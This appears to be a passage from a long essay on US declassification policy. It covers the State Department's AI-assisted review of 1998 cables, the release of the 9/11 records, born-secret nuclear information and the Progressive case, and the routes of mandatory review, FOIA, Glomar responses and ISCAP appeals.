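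In 2023 the department used the program on 121,536 cables from 1998. Reviewers first read a sample to train the program on new topics and current sensitivities. It then scored the whole collection in 20 minutes. On this first pass it cleared 72,891 cables, marked 1,427 for continued secrecy and left 47,218 undecided.

People then checked the results, the data scientists retrained the program, and people checked again. After retraining, only 8 percent of cables remained undecided.

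| Program's decision | Human agreement, first check | Human agreement, second check |
|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 99.9% of 1,587 cables | 99.5% of 2,037 cables |
| Withhold | 86.9% of 1,427 cables | 58.1% of 405 cables |

Stehle and colleagues say the drop to 58.1 percent occurred because reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, and report that explaining the policy again solved the problem. If so, the program had exposed an inconsistency among the reviewers checking it.

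People read about 20 percent of the 1998 cables, including every one that the program had marked for withholding. The department exempted 2 percent of the collection and cleared the other 98 percent as far as its own interests were concerned. The 99.5 percent figure is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a program that cleared every cable would have been correct about 98 percent of the time.

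People did not read about 97,000 of the cables. If reviewers would have objected to between 0.1 and 0.5 percent of those, as in the two checks, the program let through roughly 100 to 490 cables that they would have withheld. The department withheld about 2,400, so on these assumptions the program missed between 4 and 17 percent of the cables that reviewers would have considered sensitive. The estimate is shaky because it rests on perhaps a dozen disagreements, some of which may have been the reviewers' mistakes. But the share of sensitive cables missed is more useful to a security official than overall accuracy, and an agency could measure it by having people read a larger sample of what the program clears.

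The program can also learn past reviewers' mistakes. If they withheld too much, it will do the same and still score well when its decisions are compared with theirs.

By June 2024 the program had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), and the department was publishing some of the cleared ones online each month. It was also adapting the program to other kinds of files and trying to get better at spotting other agencies' information. Timothy Kootz, a State Department official, said in Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026) that the tools were faster and more consistent than a human team. He expected the cable workload to grow fivefold in the coming years. The article, based on a panel that a software vendor sponsored, gives no new error rates.

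### The September 11 records

Permanent records written in 2001, including those about the September 11 attacks, reach their ordinary deadline for declassification on December 31, 2026. In *PIDB Calls for the Review and Release of All 9/11 Records* (January 2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, called for a review of everything about the attacks that was still classified. The 9/11 Commission alone compiled nearly 570 cubic feet of records. The Freedom of the Press Foundation predicted in *Many 9/11 records should be automatically declassified next year* (2025) that the deadline would not make the 9/11 records public.

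Some of the most important records came out early. On September 11, 2026, the government released the commission's 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings and its interviews with five senior officials, including Condoleezza Rice and George Tenet. The board had listed both sets of records as priorities in May. The CIA (2026) released 71 related briefing products the same day, including more than 100 pages the public had never seen.

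Years of lobbying and the anniversary of the attacks led to the release of the 9/11 records, not the 25-year rule. The commission worked mainly in 2003 and 2004, so papers it wrote then would not turn 25 until 2028 or 2029. The board had appealed to ISCAP for the summary in 2022 and wrote to President Trump in June 2026. The National Security Council then told ISCAP to review the records, and agencies read them line by line, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026).

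The Public Interest Declassification Board (2026) explained that it asked for the summary instead of all the underlying briefings because reviewing those would have involved a large volume of highly sensitive records at several agencies. Most old files have no such board pushing for their release. According to ClearanceJobs, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, told the board's January meeting that the September 11 records include executive, legislative and even private papers under different legal standards. The date on a record therefore doesn't determine when the public will see it, and researchers may find many of the 2001 files still closed in January 2027.

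### Bulk release or a reader for every page

Reading every page is the safest method for the pages reviewers get to, but the rest stay closed until they are reviewed. The State Department's results suggest that most of this delay protects nothing, at least for diplomatic cables, since 98 percent of the 1998 collection needed no protection on the department's behalf. Intelligence files presumably contain a much higher share of real secrets.

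Opening files in bulk is quick, but it relies on knowing what is in them. The 2006 audit confirmed that genuine secrets had been released this way. Combest's worry that hostile analysts could combine thousands of harmless-looking pages also applies most strongly to bulk release.

A sensible compromise is to sort files by risk, read the dangerous ones closely and check only a random sample of the others. Sampling can miss sensitive pages, though. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen pages from a large collection and find nothing sensitive, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one page in 1,000 is sensitive. A collection of a million pages could still contain almost 1,000 sensitive ones.

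This may be an acceptable risk for old trade negotiations. But the nuclear information the Energy Department was looking for appeared on one page in 30,000, and the same sample would miss something that rare about 90 percent of the time. When a single page could do enormous harm, a clean sample is not enough reason to release the rest of the boxes.

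## Nuclear secrets, which have no expiry date

The 25-year deadline suits secrets that become less dangerous with age. A nuclear weapon design may stay dangerous, because the physics doesn't change and a 1950s design could still help a country that has never built a bomb. The United States covers such knowledge under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, which sets no end date for secrecy.

### Secret from the moment it exists

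The law grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. After the war, universities and companies pressed the government to release the project's science. In November 1945 the project's head, General Leslie Groves, asked his science adviser Richard Tolman to work out what could safely be released. The project published the first declassification guide the following March, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present (RDD-7)* (2001). That August, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Energy Department. The act also created a new kind of secret called Restricted Data.

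Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, and Restricted Data now means all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Nuclear information is secret from the start and stays in its category until the government declassifies it or moves it to another one. Under Obama's order, by contrast, information is classified only once an official decides that it should be. The usual term for nuclear information's default secrecy is "born secret", which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* explains as "classified from conception".

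The Act also covers private work. If a physicist with no government contract works out something new about bomb design, the Energy Department can classify it. Obama's order would not allow this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) reserves the decision for the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary. They must make it in writing and announce it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but the announcement doesn't have to reveal what the physicist found.

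In practice, "born secret" means that new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification has judged it. The director can keep it secret only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and must not classify it if there is significant doubt. When an agency sends in a document that no existing guide covers, the director has 90 days to decide, and the agency must protect it as at least Secret in the meantime. If the director keeps the information classified, the secrecy has no end date.

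The director also starts from a list of presumptions. Basic science, civilian power reactors and most health and safety information are generally unclassified. Detailed weapon designs, including designs of retired weapons, are generally secret.

### Formerly Restricted Data is still secret

"Formerly Restricted Data" is still classified, despite its name. The 1954 Act created this category for facts mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the armed forces keep them, so that people could handle those facts much like other military secrets. The Energy and Defense Departments must both agree to move information into the category and again to declassify it, so either department can keep a fact secret by refusing.

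A smaller category covers intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs. Information leaves this category when the department declassifies the comparable American information, which is close to an expiry event.

Obama's order covers secrets about other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones. Their key design concepts can stay secret for more than 50 years, but keeping them secret past 75 requires ISCAP's approval, which nuclear designs never need.

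| Information | Who can end the secrecy | Automatic deadline | Final appeal within government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary secret | The agency responsible for it | 25 years, unless exempt | ISCAP |
| Key design concept of a chemical or biological weapon | The agency responsible for it | 75 years, unless exempt | ISCAP |
| Restricted Data | Energy Department | None | An Energy Department official |
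| Formerly Restricted Data | Energy and Defense Departments together | None | An official of the department that withheld it |

Nuclear information also delays the release of ordinary secrets in the same document. Suppose a 1962 memo has one paragraph on a weapon's design, one on the foreign base that stored it and one on talks with the host government. The paragraph on the talks passed its automatic declassification deadline long ago, but a historian can't read it until an authorized reviewer has cut the other two. If a reviewer can't tell whether a page contains nuclear information, the page stays classified until the Energy or Defense Department decides.

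Congress reinforced this with a law, the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release*, that requires the Energy Department to check its own classified documents for Restricted Data before releasing them. Some Restricted Data is still released by mistake, and the department has to report these releases to Congress, as it did in the *Eighth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*.

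### What takes the place of a deadline

Instead of setting a deadline, Section 142 of the Act requires the department to review Restricted Data continuously and look for information it can declassify without undue risk. The Code of Federal Regulations implements this mainly by requiring the department to go through its classification guides topic by topic every five years and declassify whatever no longer meets the test. Other agencies "should" search their holdings for nuclear records that the public is likely to want, but they have no set schedule for doing so.

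The word "undue" means officials have to weigh the risks of publication against its benefits. They consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would undermine the classification system's credibility, and whether publishing it would help an enemy counter American weapons, help another country or a terrorist group get a bomb, or damage foreign relations. The benefits include public debate, education, economic growth and any savings for the government. Age isn't one of the considerations, so a fact from 1955 has to pass the same test as one from last year, although more people have probably worked it out by now.

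Anyone can propose that the department declassify something. The proposal must be in writing and describe the information, but it doesn't have to give a reason. This works only when outsiders know the information exists, as they do with the number of warheads in a given year.

The regulations set no time limit for answering these proposals. But people with access to nuclear secrets who formally challenge a classification are owed a first response within 60 days, and can appeal if they have received none after 180 days.

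The director of the Energy Department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to approve proposals to release Restricted Data, and also hears the final appeal when the department refuses a request for it. I don't think this is independent review in any useful sense. Even if the director is fair, no one from another agency can overrule a decision to keep a secret.

As with ordinary secrets, a leak doesn't automatically end the secrecy. If a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, the department will consider declassifying the information. Until the department declassifies it, people with access must not confirm that what they see in print is classified or correct, because confirming it could do more harm than the leak.

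In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), that would have ended these regulations after five years unless the secretary renewed them. It would not have set an expiry date for the secrets they govern. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critics objected, among other things, that regulations could expire even if the department never held the promised public consultation. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), an identical proposal was still pending.

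If the regulations lapsed, nuclear information would stay secret, because the Act itself defines it. The public would lose the five-year reviews, the right to propose a release and the procedure for appeals, unless the department replaced them. Anyone drafting a sunset clause for a secrecy regime should check which part of the regime it would end.

### What the department has released

At first, nearly everything about atomic energy was secret. The government soon released much of the chemistry, metallurgy and physics, and later some information on weapons tests, reactors, the production of nuclear materials, and the design and use of weapons. The Department of Energy grouped these decisions into chapters by subject, which also cover health and the environment, naval propulsion and fusion.

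Research on controlled fusion, which aims to produce energy by joining light atoms, shows how quickly a whole field can be declassified. In 1955 the government had declassified only its interest in the subject and where the work was being done. By 1959 it had declassified all information about the program.

These decisions were about facts rather than documents. Once the department decides that a fact is no longer secret, reviewers can leave it in every file where it appears. One decision can therefore affect a great many pages, and reviewers don't have to reconsider the fact on each one. But those files may still contain other secrets, and most of the papers recording the decisions were still classified in 2001.

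For decades, hardly anyone outside the system heard about declassification decisions. Scientists told others in their own specialties, but otherwise the news went mainly to classification officers who needed it for their work. A historian could have spent years avoiding a subject that the government had already declassified.

The US government became more open about nuclear secrets after the Cold War ended. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. Her department published its first list of declassification decisions in June 1994. It then reviewed its reasons for keeping whole subjects secret, and the group running this Fundamental Classification Policy Review reported in January 1997. That December the department issued new regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*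 (1997), which set up an Openness Advisory Panel. The current version, from 2018, has no such panel.

The review led to many releases, and then the pace dropped. In 2001 the department wrote that declassifications had become much rarer and would probably stay that way. It marked the 2002 edition of the list "Official Use Only" and did not publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009) reports that the group obtained that edition seven years later through a Freedom of Information Act request, and that it was the last in the series. Pfeiffer (2019), in *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*, asked the department for a newer version.

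Declassification continued after 2002. An index kept by the Federation of American Scientists includes a 2004 decision about the number of deployed strategic warheads and annual reports on Restricted Data for years up to 2010. But the public lost its single up-to-date list of what had become unclassified.

It is hard to tell whether the slowdown was a failure. The 1990s review may have cleared most of what was safe to release, leaving less to release afterwards. Or the department may have lost interest once the political pressure eased. I suspect pressure mattered a good deal, because the big releases came after the war, when scientists were demanding them, and after the Cold War, when a reforming secretary wanted them. The duty of continuous review applied in the quiet years too, but unlike a deadline, it lets an agency that has lost interest review the same topic every five years and keep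 it secret each time.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to use the born-secret rule to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from printing Howard Morland's "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of decisions about nuclear weapons. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine rejected the government's offer to rewrite the article without the restricted parts. On March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

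The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public or easy for a diligent person to find, and that other countries knew it or could learn it. The government replied that some of the material had never appeared in print, and that public facts can become secret when someone combines them in a revealing way. Regulations still allow officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts.

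Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, sided with the government. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that he did not believe the article's main ideas were known outside government weapons programs, and Warren also found ideas in it that he couldn't find in public sources. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that takes large factories and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid false starts and build one sooner.

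To show how much a simple idea can matter, Warren described a mistake by French physicists in the 1930s. They had not fully allowed for each split atom setting off further splits, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. Even if others were bound to get it eventually, he thought a delay could be very valuable.

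His main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which no court could correct.

This is an extreme form of Combest's argument for leaning toward secrecy. It is a serious argument, but it depends only on how bad the two mistakes would be, not on how likely each one is. Warren's own findings suggested that the article might speed up a capable country's program, which is far from causing a nuclear war. If judges only have to imagine a terrible enough outcome, they will uphold almost any restriction on weapons information.

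Warren urged the two sides to settle through mediators, but the case continued and the magazine appealed. Meanwhile Chuck Hansen, an amateur who studied nuclear weapons, wrote to Senator Charles Percy about the case and included similar material. The government got an order stopping a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter, but in September the *Madison Press Connection* printed it. The next day, the Justice Department gave up its attempt to stop both publications, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The ban on Morland's article had lasted six months and nineteen days.

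The government had also undermined its own case. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* says officials admitted that they had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as secret as the article and put them on public library shelves. The magazine was not a neutral source, but a press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, also described government experts as upset about leaks from the secret court filings.

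By suing, the government confirmed that Morland was at least partly right, and people with access to nuclear secrets are forbidden to give that kind of confirmation. If the government had kept quiet, readers would have had no official sign that the article was worth studying, and Hansen would have had no lawsuit to write about. But the government would have had to let the article appear. A government can enforce the rule against a private author only by drawing attention to what the author found.

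Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court decided the main legal question, which was whether the born-secret rule can constitutionally stop a private person from publishing their own work. Warren's ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial judge. The next private author to work out a nuclear secret could reasonably expect a different result.

### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

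Supporters of nuclear secrecy can point to how little nuclear weapons have spread. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal paper that treats the Act as a precedent for restricting AI research, Mark and Scher (2025) note that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of any other group having one. They suggest that the born-secret rule may deserve some of the credit.

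But even a terrorist group with perfect blueprints could not build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make and which governments guard closely. Treaties, inspections and alliances have also discouraged countries from building bombs. So we can't infer from the small number of nuclear powers that secrecy contributed much.

A wartime episode is better evidence because it shows how secrecy might have worked. Before the government controlled their research, physicists led by Leo Szilard agreed to hold back some of their results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. If the Americans had published, the Germans might have found their mistake.

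Nobody can know how far Germany would have got with graphite, but the episode suggests that withholding one result can hold a rival back for years. Warren's fear was similar, that publishing one result could help a rival past an obstacle. The episode also supports making secrecy temporary, because the scientists withheld the result to stay ahead in a war, and that reason ended with the war.

Critics of the system include the historian Alex Wellerstein and Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy for many years. They point to the system's drawbacks, the other ways nuclear knowledge spreads, and the historical facts kept secret alongside bomb designs. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on design information before the Atomic Energy Act existed. Other people worked out nuclear information for themselves. Warren himself mentioned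 the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

In its $22 million search of open files, for example, the Energy Department mostly withdrew facts about the military use of nuclear weapons, not their design. A foreign government might still be embarrassed if its voters learned that it hosted American bombs in 1960, but the foreign relations exemption in Obama's order could handle that diplomatic problem.

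The case for no deadline is strongest for designs and for the methods of making nuclear material, where an old secret may be as useful to a new bomb-maker as a recent one. It is much weaker for Formerly Restricted Data. The two departments can put a fact in that category only if ordinary security measures are enough to protect it, so it is hard to see why the ordinary deadline shouldn't apply too. Congress could put old deployments and stockpile figures under the 25-year rule and leave designs without a deadline. Reviewers would still have to separate the two, and some records about how the military used a weapon also reveal how it worked.

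## Asking an agency to review a secret

Automatic deadlines apply to records because of their age, whether or not anyone wants to read them. Someone who wants a particular record can ask for a mandatory declassification review, even if an agency has exempted that record from the deadlines. Section 3.5 of Obama's order requires the agency to reconsider the record and declassify whatever no longer meets the standards for secrecy. Only the review is mandatory, so the agency can still decide to keep the whole record secret.

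### What a request must contain

Almost anyone can ask an agency to review a secret, and they don't have to give a reason. The main exception is that intelligence agencies may turn away people who are neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents, according to *Mandatory review for declassification* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

The request must describe the record precisely enough for the agency to find it "with a reasonable amount of effort". A request for a memo about Laos that the CIA sent to the White House on a particular day in 1961 would probably qualify. Agencies may refuse requests for broad types of information or entire file series, so asking for everything the CIA wrote about Laos would not qualify.

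Some material is off limits however well the requester describes it:

- operational files, mainly intelligence agencies' records of how they run sources and operations, which Congress has exempted from search
- information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit
- information from the current president's own White House
- manuscripts that people with security clearances have to submit for checking before they publish

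An agency also doesn't have to repeat a review it carried out in the past two years. It can tell the requester the earlier result and how to appeal. This stops people from sending in the same request every month, but it can delay a requester with a good new argument, such as that a foreign government has decided to open its own files on the subject.

If another agency wrote the record, the agency that holds it normally has to forward the request and wait for a decision. Reviewers should read the record line by line, release any declassified passages that make sense on their own unless another law forbids it, and give a specific reason for each deletion.

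### From the request to an outside appeal

The agency has one year to decide. If it refuses any part of the request, the requester has 60 days to appeal within the agency, which should normally rule on the appeal within 60 working days. After a final refusal, the requester can appeal to ISCAP, the interagency panel.

Requesters can also appeal to ISCAP if the agency has made no first decision after one year, or has not decided an internal appeal after 180 days (eCFR, *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions*).

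Suppose three historians each send a request to a different agency on January 4, 2027. The first agency refuses after three months and takes the full 60 working days to reject the appeal. The second never replies. The third refuses on the last permitted day and ignores the appeal the historian files the next morning.

| | Prompt agency | Silent agency | Late refusal, then silence |
|---|---|---|---|
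| First answer | April 5, 2027 | None | January 4, 2028 |
| Appeal within the agency | April 6, 2027 | Not needed | January 5, 2028 |
| Final answer | July 1, 2027 | None | None |
| Earliest appeal to ISCAP | July 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| Time since the request | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

An agency could therefore delay outside review longer by refusing a request late and then ignoring the appeal than by never responding.

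The historian whose agency has not answered has only 60 days after the missed deadline to appeal to ISCAP, until about March 4, 2028. That date is easy to miss, especially if the agency keeps promising an answer. A historian who misses it would apparently have to wait for the agency to refuse, then appeal within the agency before going to ISCAP.

If an agency misses its deadline and the requester appeals to ISCAP, the panel can send the case back and give the agency another year to make its first decision, plus 30 days to allow for notification (ISOO, 2026). Even if the panel did this on the day the historian appealed, the agency could have until February 2029, more than two years after the original request.

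Agencies often miss their deadlines, and those delays account for more than half of the roughly 1,200 appeals waiting at the panel, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A shortage of staff is probably part of the reason. In fiscal 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of 97 full-time employees working on mandatory reviews, compared with 539 on Freedom of Information Act requests, according to the office.

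The office's report for that year doesn't give the number of requests or how many succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how much work those 97 people had or what a requester's chances were. Earlier annual reports did include these figures, and agencies usually released at least part of most of the pages they reviewed. That may make requesters' chances look better than they were, because people tend to request records they have reason to think an agency can release, and a page released "in part" may be missing the one sentence the requester wanted.

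### Mandatory review or the Freedom of Information Act

The main alternative to mandatory review is a request under the Freedom of Information Act. If someone asks for the same material under both procedures, the agency has to make them choose one. If they don't, the agency handles the request under the Act, unless the material is available only through mandatory review.

| | Mandatory declassification review | Freedom of Information Act |
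|---|---|---|
| What people can request | Specific classified records | Agency records, classified or not, on any subject the agency can reasonably search for |
| Time limit for a first answer | One year | 20 working days, with extensions |
| Remedy if the agency is late | Appeal to ISCAP | Lawsuit |
| Final decision | ISCAP, unless the president overrules it | Federal courts |
| Grounds for withholding | Classification, or another law that bars release | Nine exemptions, one of them for classified information |

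Mandatory review suits someone who can identify a particular document that is withheld mainly because it is classified. It is also the way to request classified papers in the libraries of presidents such as Kennedy and Johnson, because those papers were donated and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover them. The requester doesn't need a lawyer, and the final appeal goes to officials with security clearances who can read the record and disagree with the agency about how dangerous it would be to release.

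The Freedom of Information Act is better than mandatory review for someone who knows the subject but not the documents, who also wants unclassified records, or who can afford to sue. Agencies have 20 working days to respond and often take far longer over classified records. But when they miss the deadline, the requester can go to court within weeks of the request, while someone waiting for a mandatory review has no remedy for a year.

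A requester who can wait should usually try mandatory review first. ISCAP won't hear an appeal while a lawsuit over the same information is pending, or if a court has reviewed access to it in the past two years. A requester who loses at ISCAP can still start again under the Freedom of Information Act. But so many appeals are already waiting that a journalist who needs a record this year should file under the Act from the start.

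Requesters can also argue that the public needs the information even though it is still sensitive. Under section 3.1 of the order, in the text published by ISOO, agencies should declassify such information in "exceptional cases" where the public interest outweighs the likely damage. The agency head or a senior official decides, and the section creates no right to challenge that decision in court. A requester should therefore make this argument to the agency at the start.

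### How far judges defer to agencies

The Freedom of Information Act requires judges to decide for themselves whether an agency may withhold a record. It puts the burden of proof on the agency and allows judges to read the record in private. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of these cases, repeated that an agency must usually admit it has the records and give "specific, non-conclusory justifications" for withholding them.

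In classification cases, though, judges usually accept an official's sworn explanation if it is detailed and plausible. In *Novak v. Central Intelligence Agency*, a woman asked for records about her mother's officially acknowledged work for the CIA. Two of the records were more than 50 years old. The judge found that the CIA had "plausibly" explained why they were still sensitive and declined to read them, according to Mulvey's *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026* (2026).

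Some deference to agencies is reasonable because judges rarely know enough to tell what a foreign intelligence service could learn from a harmless-looking page, which was Combest's worry about bulk releases. But an agency's explanation can be plausible and wrong, and a requester can't easily rebut a description of a document that only the agency has read. A panel that can read the record is better able to catch an exaggerated claim, even though its members work for the government.

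Judges don't always accept what an agency tells them. The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, asked the CIA for records on subjects including nuclear cooperation with Middle Eastern countries. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. According to the Department of Justice's *Govt Accountability Project v. CIA* (2021), the judge wouldn't rule for the agency on unsolicited messages from outsiders. He didn't order their release either, and allowed both sides to argue the point again.

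A request can lead an agency to classify information for the first time. The order allows this if the government has not officially made the information public, but the agency must decide document by document, with a senior official involved. The same requirements apply when an agency reclassifies information after a missed end date. In *Crisman v. Department of Justice*, a requester argued that the department had broken an earlier version of the rules by letting an FBI official classify a record after a request arrived. The court rejected the argument because an earlier appeals court decision had allowed that kind of delegation (Mulvey, 2026, *Court opinion issued Feb. 3, 2026*).

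### Neither confirming nor denying

Sometimes an agency won't say whether it has the record. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*. In the 1970s, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the ship. Section 3.6(a) of Obama's order allows this response when the existence or nonexistence of the records is itself classified.

Suppose someone asks the CIA for its file on a foreign scientist who may have been an informant. If the agency replied that it had 40 pages but couldn't release them, it would reveal its interest in him. It has to give the same answer whether or not it has a file, because if it refused to answer only when a file existed, people would soon work out that a refusal meant yes. A letter from the CIA (2013) about a named man used the standard wording, that the agency "can neither confirm nor deny the existence or nonexistence" of the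 records.

The answer is reasonable in a case like the scientist's, but it gives the requester very little to argue against. An ordinary refusal at least confirms that a record exists, and a partly released document shows where each deletion is and the reason for it. After a Glomar response, the requester doesn't know whether an appeal could produce a thousand pages or nothing.

The best way to defeat a Glomar response in court is to show that the government has already officially acknowledged the information. News reports and leaks are generally not enough. In *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*, the institute wanted to know whether intelligence agencies had learned of a threat to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before his murder in 2018. The agencies refused to say whether they had any relevant records, and the appeals court upheld the refusal in 2021.

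The same court later let the CIA refuse to say whether it had records about its "operational control" of Camp VII, a prison at Guantánamo Bay. The requester, James Connell, was a lawyer for one of the prisoners. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Connell, objected in *Appeals Court Allows CIA to Continue Abusing Glomar Responses to Evade Accountability* that public evidence already showed that the records existed. The CIA's position is easier to defend if a foreign government would learn something from an official confirmation that it couldn't learn from press reports, and harder if the existence of the records is already obvious.

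ISCAP can review these answers too. It upheld one from the CIA in January 2026 and another in August, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* (2026). The appeals are numbered 2013-004 and 2019-020, so the requesters seem to have waited about thirteen and seven years. They still don't know whether the records exist.

### Knowing what to ask for

The biggest weakness of mandatory review is that requesters must already know what to ask for. Historians in a presidential library can often work this out. When archivists remove a classified document from an open box, they leave a sheet in its place that typically gives the document's type and date, which a historian can copy into a request. Footnotes, memoirs and partly released documents provide similar leads.

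Without a lead to a specific record, a requester has little chance. The records that agencies review are therefore the ones that already left some public trace, such as papers about famous crises, and the best-hidden secrets attract the fewest requests. A Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that a record exists, makes this worse by withholding the clue that would help someone write a more precise request.

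Congress can get around the problem by ordering the review of a whole subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) gives the example of a law that required the director of national intelligence to declassify information about the September 11 attacks, without anyone having to name a document. But the law required the director to do this "appropriately", which left the government a lot of room to decide what to release. Congress also rarely takes this much interest in old files.

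### Challenges from inside the government

Authorized holders of a secret already know it exists. Section 1.8 of the order allows any of them, including those at other agencies, to challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. They can also argue that unclassified information should be classified.

The procedure is simpler and faster than the public one. The eCFR's *Classification* requires a written challenge, but the person making it only has to ask why the information is classified, or classified at a certain level. An engineer holding the report that quotes the old radar memo could write one line asking why a sentence that became unclassified in 2036 was still marked Secret. Agencies must handle such challenges separately from public requests, so the engineer wouldn't have to wait for them to process historians' requests first.

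The agency should respond within 60 days. The engineer can take the challenge to ISCAP if the agency hasn't responded after 120 days, or if it leaves an internal appeal unanswered for 90 days. As with public requests, the agency can decline to process a challenge if someone has challenged the same information in the past two years. The information stays classified until there is a final decision.

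The order forbids retribution and requires agencies to offer a review by an impartial official or panel. But the engineer still has to question a decision that a superior may have made. Even a successful challenge may change a document's marking without making the document public.

In fiscal 2024, ISCAP received just one appeal of this kind, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel agreed with the agency that the information was classified but told it to mark more precisely which portions were secret. Those markings could help the next person who has to quote the document see which sentences they may repeat freely.

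Fear of complaining is only one possible reason why such a large system had just one appeal in a year. The regulations encourage people to raise doubts informally first, and a classifier may fix a bad marking after a phone call. Employees may also not know about the procedure, or may decide that following an unnecessary marking is less trouble than challenging it. To tell these explanations apart, an overseer would need to know how many challenges agencies receive and how they resolve them, and to ask employees who never filed one why they didn't.

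## Appealing to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel

If an agency refuses or ignores a request, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which Bill Clinton created in the 1995 order that introduced automatic declassification. Its members can read the secret record and often overrule the agency. But they decide few cases. In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on 14 appeals from requesters, while about 1,200 were waiting.

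### Who sits on the panel

ISCAP's six permanent members represent the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the president's national security advisor and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The CIA director can appoint a temporary seventh voting member for cases about information that originated with the CIA. The Information Security Oversight Office provides the staff, and its director is the panel's executive secretary.

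The panel is independent of the agency that refused the request but is still part of the government. Several members come from bodies that classify information themselves, and the National Archives is the only body represented whose main work includes giving the public access to records.

ISCAP has four functions. It decides appeals from people who requested a mandatory declassification review. It also decides appeals from authorized holders of classified information who challenged its classification from inside the government. It approves, rejects or amends agencies' exemptions from automatic declassification, and it informs senior officials and the public of its decisions on appeals.

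The panel can therefore approve a rule that an agency later uses against a requester. In fiscal 2024, for example, it approved an updated declassification guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But under the procedures that ISOO issued in August 2026, the panel can still decide on appeal that specific information no longer needs protection, even if a guide would keep it secret for longer.

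The panel's members decide by majority vote, so an agency can't block a release on its own. When the CIA or the Defense Department has withheld an entire 30- or 40-year-old document, the other members often vote to release most or all of it, according to *Unredacted*, the blog of the National Security Archive. The Archive is a private research group that requests and publishes declassified records.

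The panel's decisions bind the whole government, and only the president can overturn them. Under Obama's order, the head of an agency that loses can appeal to the president through the national security advisor, but requesters have no such right. The information stays classified until the president decides the agency's appeal.

### The CIA's veto from 2003 to 2009

For several years the CIA had more power over the panel than any other agency. George W. Bush's order of March 2003 let the director of central intelligence, who then ran the CIA, object when the panel voted to declassify the agency's information. The director had to determine that release could damage national security and reveal either a human source or how the agency used an intelligence source or method. The information then stayed secret unless the president reversed the director on appeal. Obama's order of December 2009 dropped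 this veto.

The president had the final say under both orders, but they differed on who had to appeal to him. Under Bush's order, the director could keep a record secret by objecting, and anyone who still wanted it released had to appeal. Now the agency that wants secrecy has to appeal. Few officials will want to take up a president's time with a memo from 1964, so whoever has to appeal will probably lose most of these disputes.

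The veto had a reasonable purpose, because the CIA is responsible for its informants' safety and officials from other departments might miss a detail that would identify one. But the CIA's representative can point out that detail before the panel votes, and the director can appeal to the president afterwards. The veto therefore mattered most when the director could not convince the other members and either did not expect to convince the president or did not want to try.

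### From an appeal to a posted document

Suppose an agency gives a historian its final refusal on July 1, 2027, and she appeals to ISCAP on July 15. Under the 2026 procedures, her case goes through these steps:

1. The staff check that the appeal meets the panel's rules, and close it if it doesn't.
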